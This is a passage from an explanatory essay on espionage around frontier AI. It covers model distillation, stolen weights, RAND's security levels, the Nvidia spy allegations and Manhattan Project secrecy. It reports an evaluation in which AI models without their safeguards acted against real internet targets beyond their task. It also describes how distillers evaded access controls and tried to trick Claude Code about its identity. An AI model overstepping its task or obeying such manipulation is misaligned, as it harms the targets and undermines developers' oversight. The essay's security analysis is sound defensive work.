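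On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding has since appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated.

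The State Department then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's claim that MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator, had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The sanctions show what the US government believes about these companies, but officials didn't have to prove it to a jury.

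### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning steps, the company can train on those too. Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI researchers use legitimately, though *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an attack. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model after getting around the competitor's rules on who may use it and for what purpose.

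In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million such exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A developer checking accounts one at a time may therefore see nothing unusual, so it has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made a much broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

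According to the agencies, the companies sent many of their requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that helps customers evade American developers' regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. They also checked the quality of the answers, in case a developer had noticed them and started giving worse ones.

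The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so if this is right, Moonshot collected the data in at most about three months. The agencies also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

The account of DeepSeek is less consistent. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models, though they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These oddities are a reason not to rely on every item, but they don't refute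 the central accusation, which fits what Anthropic had already reported.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. This is plausible for some stages of training but not all. A leading model learns from trillions of tokens in pretraining, so a few billion tokens of answers could supply only a tiny part of that. The same amount would matter much more in the later stages, when a model learns to reason, write software and use tools. Most of the abilities the agencies list come from those stages. The companies would still need a good pretrained model and plenty of computing power of their own.

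In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But it also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models, so not everything that reaches Chinese developers is stolen. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't check everything the investigators saw.

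The agencies write that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". They make this claim in their summary and again in the section on attribution, but don't explain how they know in either place. Even if the government knew, that wouldn't show that it ordered the copying or gave the companies material from its spies. On the published evidence, distillation is mainly the work of rival firms.

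China rejects the broader accusation of theft. The Associated Press reported that after the October sanctions, China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'" and credited basic research, investment, independent innovation and open cooperation. The ministry was responding to the Ding case and didn't address the details of the distillation campaigns. Its explanation could be partly right even if the agencies are too, since only a company with skilled researchers could make good use of the answers.

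### Why stolen weights would be worse

Distilling a model produces an imitation that will be best at the kinds of questions the distiller thought to ask, and may be much weaker elsewhere. Someone who steals the weights gets the model itself, including abilities that nobody has yet discovered.

A thief can also steal weights earlier than they can distill a model. Distillation requires querying the model, which outsiders can normally do only after its release. Someone with access to the developer's computers could take the weights months earlier, perhaps before the developer had finished testing the model. In 2009, MichaelGR feared the theft of a nearly finished system. Today that would mean stealing the weights, because distillation would work only if somebody inside the company gave the thief access to the unreleased model.

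Developers can also do more about distillation while it is happening, because every request passes through their own systems or those of a company that resells access. They can look for suspicious accounts and close them, share information with competitors and, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. None of this works once somebody has copied the weights onto another computer, because the developer can't see what the thief asks the model and can't withdraw it.

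### A suspected operation around Nvidia

The clearest signs of a state intelligence service come from a case about chips, not models or research. *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (Swan, Barnes and Haberman, November 2026) reported that a businesswoman was having an affair with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to the article's unnamed sources, US intelligence reports described contacts between her and an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. The sources also said US agencies had evidence that her business partner worked with the same ministry.

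Megaspeed, Alice Huang's former company, bought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. Some went to data centres in South-east Asia that served Chinese companies such as Alibaba, and US officials suspect that others reached China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed says Huang officially left in August 2025.

US investigators haven't concluded that she was a spy. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that his department hadn't determined whether she was a Chinese operative, and Beijing denies that she was. Bloomberg's *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has confirmed an investigation. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Lover Was in Contact With Chinese Spy Agency Officer* (2026) points out that contact with an intelligence officer doesn't establish that the ministry recruited her, and that the disclosures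 don't establish that she passed on confidential information. Jensen Huang, who resigned on 11 November, denies wrongdoing. He testified before Congress on 3 December, according to Sanger, Mickle and colleagues' *How the Nvidia spy scandal revealed the AI arms race*.

If the suspicions are correct, Chinese intelligence was willing to approach the AI industry at its highest level. It would still be an attempt to get equipment, and Nvidia isn't one of the companies racing to build AGI. But a state that steals model weights also needs advanced chips to make much use of them.

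### The missing evidence about weights

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for information about their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click if it stole the weights of an advanced model.

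Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation, but few cases of stolen weights were known. The companies and the Chinese embassy didn't immediately respond to her requests for comment. Khanna can't compel the companies to answer by himself, and they could reply privately, so his letters may not add much to what the public knows.

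The best-known loss of model weights so far was a leak, not foreign espionage. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with researchers.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, has gone much further than Khanna. After resigning, he told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both companies and could steal their advances whenever it wanted. When asked how sure he was about the spies, he answered "90%". Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* recounts the exchange but mentions no incident, document or suspect that he offered as evidence. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. The consultancy Gladstone AI has also claimed that the laboratories are penetrated.

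Coxon probably knows a lot about how researchers at these companies handle secrets. That helps him judge whether a spy could succeed, but it wouldn't normally tell him whether a spy was there, so his 90% is best treated as a personal estimate.

A simple calculation shows how little it takes to reach such a number. Suppose that a company has 5,000 employees and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of secretly working for a foreign state. The chance that there is at least one spy is

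1 − (1 − *p*)^5000

The answer is about 92% if *p* is one in 2,000 and about 10% if *p* is one in 50,000. No public evidence favours one value over the other, so a reasonable person could arrive at Coxon's figure or at a much lower one.

Coxon's second claim, that China could steal the companies' advances at any time, doesn't follow from the first. An agent might work in an office with no access to model weights, or know only a few useful methods. A state may also have recruited someone years ago and not yet asked for anything important.

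Antena 3 also reports, citing the think tank MacroPolo, that researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States. This explains why Coxon's claim could alarm people inside the companies, but it isn't evidence of spying. Even Ding, the one Chinese employee in these cases whom a jury convicted of theft, was working for himself as far as the court could establish.

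### What can be inferred from silence?

The lack of known thefts is not evidence that thefts are happening, because it is at least as likely if nobody has stolen anything. Still, people who worry about espionage often point out that a successful spy leaves no trace. They are right to warn against complacency, since Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project went unnoticed for years.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model. They also think that such a theft would have an 80% chance of staying out of public view. If there was no theft, assume that there would certainly be no credible report of one. After hearing no report, their estimate should be

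(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 17%

The silence has barely changed their estimate. If they thought a theft had only a 30% chance of staying hidden, the same calculation would give about 7%. Silence can't raise the estimate, and it should lower it more if a theft would be harder to hide.

A theft could stay hidden from the public for a long time, because the victim has to notice it, work out who did it and decide to disclose it. Ding uploaded files for about a year and still had them in December 2023. Google eventually detected and reported the theft, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but a trained intelligence officer would probably have been more careful than an engineer who advertised Google's technology to investors. Anthropic took until late July 2026 to disclose breaches by its own models that dated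 back to April, even though those models weren't trying to hide from a foreign counterintelligence service.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged, in its August risk report, that its defences aren't good enough against sophisticated insiders or the most skilled state hackers. An intruder who can defeat a company's defences may well be able to avoid its alarms too. A company that discovers a theft may stay quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may do so to protect its sources. The public heard about the alleged contacts in the Nvidia case roughly a year and a half after they supposedly began.

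On the other hand, secrets of this kind do come out. The Nvidia allegations became public because people who knew about the intelligence talked to reporters. American officials have also been keen to accuse China of taking AI technology, and a proven theft of weights would support their argument far better than anything in the September advisory. Anyone who used a stolen model widely would risk exposure, because its answers might resemble the original's too closely. A theft from two years ago is therefore less likely to still be secret than one from last month.

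States may also have committed few thefts because they have had little need to. A Chinese company can already get much of what it wants by paying for a model's answers, and a model released today will be out of date within a year. An intelligence service with an agent inside an American company might not risk exposing the agent to steal such a model. It would have a much stronger reason to take that risk if the company seemed close to AGI, so even an absence of thefts up to 2026 would be weak evidence about what will happen once a company is near AGI.

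The known cases are also a biased sample of what spies and competitors do. Distillation leaves a record on the victim's computers, so Anthropic could count the exchanges. An employee who memorises an important method leaves no record there, and someone who copies weights may delete the record. A count of known incidents would therefore overstate distillation's share and understate espionage's, though nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can say by how much.

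## Could an AI developer keep out a determined state?

An AI developer probably could not keep out one of the most capable states today if that state made stealing its model weights a priority. Good defences therefore probably do not explain the lack of known weight thefts. Security specialists often rate a developer's defences on a five-step scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly at about the third step.

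### How RAND's scale works

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, such as money, skilled people and existing access to the target. An intelligence service's routine operations usually fall into the fourth class, and only the few it cares about most fall into the fifth. The largest fifth-class operations are comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

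RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights and, with the experts' help, estimated on a scale from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND usually put a defence into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it was meant to stop, then adjusted the levels after more discussion with the experts. Eight methods are probably beyond the three weaker classes but not beyond states, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defence against them.

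| Level | Attacks it should stop | What it adds to the level below | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Standard commercial security products and basic access rules | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good practice throughout the company, with weights only on monitored servers | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Strict limits on who can reach the weights and what they can do with them | 2 |
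| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Isolated storage, with the most important protections in hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, and supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

At SL3, a company must assume an attacker may already be inside, perhaps as an employee, so it gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4, it also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is working on it, and physically limits how fast data can leave.

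A rough calculation shows how such a limit can slow theft but also restrict normal use. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. If the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying the weights would take more than six years. But that rate allows only about 2,000 tokens of text a second, far too few for a popular product. A limit of 5 megabytes a second would allow about a million tokens a second, but a thief who could secretly use all of that capacity would have the weights in under five days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

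Extra layers of security help because an intruder has to get through all of them. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, an intruder would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Real layers are rarely that independent, since one corrupt administrator may be able to let an intruder through several.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts agreed fairly well on the lower levels but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale therefore summarises expert judgement, and RAND does not offer it as a standard for certifying companies.

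### The assessment of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", The Free Press Journal reported. She now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

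In the replies that Newsit summarised, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state threats, and said that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security that requires cooperation with government. OpenAI said that securing its models was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Anthropic had also said in its August risk report that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

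Earlier estimates make the report more believable. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish put most AI laboratories between SL2 and SL3, which he called an informed guess. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then led Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* later described the leading companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. These judgements may not be independent, since people in a small field talk to one another, but none of them puts the companies close to SL5.

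A company at SL3 is two levels short of what it would need against a top-priority operation. It also falls short against the routine operations of leading states, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. So a state might succeed without making an AI company one of its few top targets.

### Why would a state try?

In LessWrong's 2009 question-and-answer thread, one member argued that spies would have to believe in AGI's power before they tried to steal it. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), gave reasons to expect espionage even without that belief. AI can improve drones, submarine detection and hacking tools, and states already steal this kind of technology. Between 2011 and 2013, for example, Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies. A state might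 also steal from AI companies for commercial reasons, because the companies' work is valuable and hard to reproduce.

Ladish and Heim were most worried about a state that came to see AGI as strategically decisive. Its officials can read the same books and essays that persuaded private researchers, and they may fear that a rival will build AGI first. Ladish and Heim stressed that a state acts on its beliefs, whether or not they are true. A government could steal a model that turns out to be useless, or ignore one that would have changed the balance of power.

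China has the means to try to break into an AI developer. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites Chinese intrusions at Microsoft and the State Department. Ladish's favourite examples include China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, and the theft of 22 million personnel records from the US government. These cases show that even defenders with money and strong motives can be breached, but not how often states fail against well-defended targets, because few people hear about the failures.

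### A problem for engineers?

Ladish was nonetheless more hopeful about security than about alignment. He argued that engineers already know how to secure most of the separate parts of an AI company's systems, so the work requires no new scientific discovery. It is hard because there are so many parts, including staff laptops, training clusters, customer services and code from outside suppliers. He also saw quick progress. Anthropic's security team grew from two people working part-time when he left in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

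His view gained some support in August 2026, when RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 buildings made with proven technology. They would run finished models behind devices that let data travel in only one direction. This conclusion is more optimistic than RAND's in 2024, but it applies only to finished models. The buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company developing AGI has to keep changing its newest model, the one a spy would most want, so that model could be training somewhere less secure even if the company's finished models were fully protected.

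Developers may also have to replace some of their buildings. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, told TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025 that companies could have dozens of data centres that they can't secure to the necessary level. He and his co-author also claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. They withheld the details, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is roughly right, a state could sabotage a project far more cheaply than it could steal from it. RAND's scale measures only protection against theft.

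People are the hardest part to secure by engineering. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post pointed out that even the NSA and CIA haven't managed to keep out every mole. He suggested that any important change to the system should need approval from more people than the expected number of moles. This rule makes sense for protecting weights, because a company can put them behind a few controls, but it doesn't help much when one employee remembers a valuable method.

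Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to such methods and found them much harder to protect than weights. Algorithmic secrets exist in code, messages, documents and conversations, and a useful idea may be short enough to pass on in one conversation. Experts in the study rated getting these secrets through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The potential loss is also large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole three years of improvements could train an equally good model with about one twenty-third of the computing power.

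### What stronger security costs

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admitted that this estimate wasn't well calibrated. He thought the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. The biggest burden may be slower work, which is harder to budget for.

Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more strictly and limit what employees can access. She warned that these measures would slow model improvements and have a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can reduce the conflict between security and research by letting many researchers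 use a model without being able to copy it.

Protecting algorithmic secrets would interfere more with people's lives. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two highest levels may involve government-standard vetting, separate shielded offices, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers would also know less about one another's work. That helps against spies, but a complaint from a separate 2011 LessWrong thread about secret projects applies here too, that secrecy leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

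A developer in a race has strong reasons to avoid these costs. If a company spent a third of its budget on security and its progress slowed in proportion, a year's work would take 18 months. Assuming a proportional slowdown is crude, but the leading models are now so close that even a much shorter delay could put a company behind its rivals. Companies do accept some delay for security. Anthropic, for instance, delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights.

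The benefit to the public also depends on what the other companies do. If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches SL5, a state can still steal from either of the other two. The secure company has paid for SL5, but the danger to everyone else has hardly changed. Companies do buy some security voluntarily, to protect their own commercial secrets. But Ladish thought this motive would take them only to SL3, or perhaps SL4 in a few cases.

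If he is right, voluntary effort won't be enough. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the law should require it. RAND has studied how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. An essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and shares authors with RAND's 2024 report. A common rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage among American companies, but they would still fear falling behind China.

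### Does capable AI help the thief or the defender?

AI systems that can find weaknesses in software are useful to both attackers and defenders. By April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that a version of GPT-5.5 could complete a complex "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, described this result to Congress and said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were already using AI agents in their operations. The AISI result suggests that some of the skilled work in a break-in is becoming easier to automate, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 could steal an AI company's weights, because the test used a simulated network.

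AI makes hacking skill easier to acquire, which probably helps weaker attackers most. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that the share of AI-using cyber actors it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second. Part of that rise could come from changes in which actors Anthropic detects. But if criminals and smaller states are gaining abilities that only leading intelligence services used to have, a company with SL3 defences is less safe than it was in 2024, even if it has maintained those defences. China gains less in skill because it already employs many specialists, though AI could still let it attack more targets at once.

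Defenders also have some advantages. An AI developer can use its best model before anyone outside has access to it, to search its own code for flaws, test repairs and review far more security records than its staff could read. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team that can discover previously unknown flaws, and AI should make such a team easier to build. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, recommends giving defenders the strongest capabilities first. The large AI companies support the Forum, so he has an interest in presenting AI as part of the solution, but his argument is sound for software flaws.

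A model that is excellent at finding software flaws gives its developer less protection against the mistake of trusting the wrong people with access. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began, although using a model is very different from copying its weights.

Developers' own agents create another difficulty. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a late July evaluation by AISI that included Claude Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, about 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report.

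The evaluation is relevant to how companies protect weights from insiders, although it didn't test whether a model would help a foreign state or steal weights, and its unusual conditions make the 8% a poor guide to everyday use. SL3 depends on limiting who can access the weights, while companies now give large numbers of agents access to code and computers. An agent that oversteps its task could open a route for an intruder even if no spy had recruited it. A company would need to restrict and monitor its agents at least as carefully as its employees, which would reduce some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

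Neither AISI evaluation set an AI-assisted state against an AI-assisted developer, so AI's overall effect on weight security is uncertain. For now, AI probably increases the number of attackers who could get past an SL3 defence faster than it improves that defence. A developer could reverse this by using its early access to fix flaws before attackers find them and by keeping its own agents away from the weights.

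### Would an easy theft be a likely one?

RAND's scores estimate how feasible theft would be for an attacker who already wants the weights. They don't measure how many states want them or what a state would gain. The companies' weak defences make it less likely that difficulty alone would deter China, but China may see little need to steal today's models while Chinese companies can learn so much by collecting the models' answers.

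In 2024, Ladish expected that a state had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets, though he offered no specific case. He also thought that the models of the time weren't powerful enough for such a theft to be catastrophic. If a nearly finished AGI had equally weak defences, its theft could do far more harm.

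## What did espionage and secrecy change in the making of the atomic bomb?

In the argument about AGI and spies, people who want research kept secret cite the physicists who withheld atomic research from Nazi Germany, and people who fear espionage cite the Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project. Withholding results probably hindered the German programme less than admirers of the secrecy once thought. Spying may have brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, though some historians doubt that anyone can measure this.

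### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear energy in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of a nucleus. He realised that if a nucleus struck by one particle released two, the reaction could spread from nucleus to nucleus in a chain. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

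News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to prepare for it.

Only two groups were then testing whether fission releases neutrons, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and in March they reported that fission does release neutrons. Columbia's physicists had made the same discovery, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay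 their papers, but after the French publication he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard objected that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number.

At the end of March, Szilard's friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, doubted that every laboratory would respect a pact promoted by two refugees, and feared losing money for nuclear power if others published first. They had also read a mistaken press report that Americans had announced the discovery. On 22 April, *Nature* printed their estimate of three to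 four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

Weart credits this paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, where physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The paper also contradicts the claim in the 2009 LessWrong thread that the chain reaction stayed secret because Szilard saw the danger. Szilard did see it early, but the essential facts were in print before the war began.

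Physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war began in September 1939. Americans mostly continued until June 1940, when France was falling and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit, so that they wouldn't lose credit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American journals printed on fission, without any government involvement.

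One serious leak happened just before that. On 15 June two able Berkeley physicists published the first step in a process that leads to plutonium, because they hadn't connected their work with the fission problem. Louis Turner of Princeton had predicted the rest of the process and had just agreed to withhold his paper. A voluntary system depends on authors recognising which of their results are dangerous.

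### Did the silence mislead Germany?

Keeping a measurement of carbon secret supposedly changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons, and in April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed after George Pegram, who oversaw the group, also asked. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany came to rely on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart argued that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

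*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt this. Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. To separate the effect of impurities from that of carbon, he burned some of the graphite and measured the ash. Much of the boron escaped during the burning, so he wrongly attributed its absorption to the carbon. The same problem of missing boron puzzled Fermi within two weeks of Bothe. Both men also used too low a figure for how often carbon scatters neutrons, which made Bothe's absorption value for his graphite about a fifth too high.

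Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. When the German army reviewed the work in February 1942, it knew about the boron but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. According to corrected figures from Park and colleagues, the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the purest graphite in Fermi's first working reactor. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave the work the highest wartime priority. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, three months before Fermi made his measurement, and it needed its own coke for steel.

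Fermi's figure was almost certainly right by mistake, and Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value from theory. Publishing Fermi's figure might have made the Germans doubt Bothe sooner, but it wouldn't have given them pure graphite. Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium may have mattered more. Even so, Walker (2014) writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* that Heisenberg and his closest colleagues knew their work on reactors and isotope separation was leading towards an atomic bomb.

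### The spies and what they passed on

Censoring journals does not stop a colleague from handing over unpublished work. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist and communist who had fled Germany, was already informing the Soviets when he came from Britain to join the Manhattan Project. Ted Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. Money mattered little to either man. Hall said the Soviet Union should know about the weapon so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of the explanations Hall gave decades later and thinks that ego may have played a large part too.

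The security forces at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spies. American and British intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study funded by a Stanford fellowship on existential risk, gives several reasons for the failure. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for security but were hostile to each other. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was particularly worried that Congress would discover its cost. The project also needed the best scientists it could get, many of whom sympathised with the Soviet Union.

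Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Manhattan Project's employees spied, but those who did gave the Soviets about 10,000 pages. These included methods of separating uranium, plans for the plant at Oak Ridge and the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two different people. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design wasn't American disinformation. This mattered a lot to the leaders of the Soviet programme, who had reason to expect execution if their first test failed.

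The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of uranium. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. The poor ore that remained was good enough to make plutonium, but a uranium bomb would have taken the Soviets longer and cost more. The stolen information therefore weakened the American strategy of controlling the uranium supply.

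### How much time did spying save?

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. The study quotes the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, spying shortened the American monopoly from about six or seven years to four. The study describes a saving of two to three years as easy to believe, although it says Holloway's figure is apparently a subjective guess.

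Wellerstein thinks it is very hard to quantify how much espionage saved the Soviets, because they redid all the work independently. He adds that most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and that the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves. In his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin left open whether they saved any time, since they checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepted that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty.

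The study replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This is persuasive for each task on its own, but the slowest task determines the date of the first test. Gordin writes that the uranium shortage and damaged heavy industry slowed the Soviets most. If they had a stolen bomb design but still had to wait for plutonium, the design would have saved them little time, and information about how to produce plutonium would have saved more.

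Saving even a little time can matter. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but supported one in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans. According to the study, without espionage the Korean War might well have come later, or not at all.

### The Smyth Report

The Soviets could also learn from an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which the US government published within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Smyth Report described the scale of the effort and the general methods but left out many technical details. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about the bomb, and expected the Soviets to learn most of what the report contained anyway. They also hoped that one authorised account would stop reporters and thousands of former employees from revealing more.

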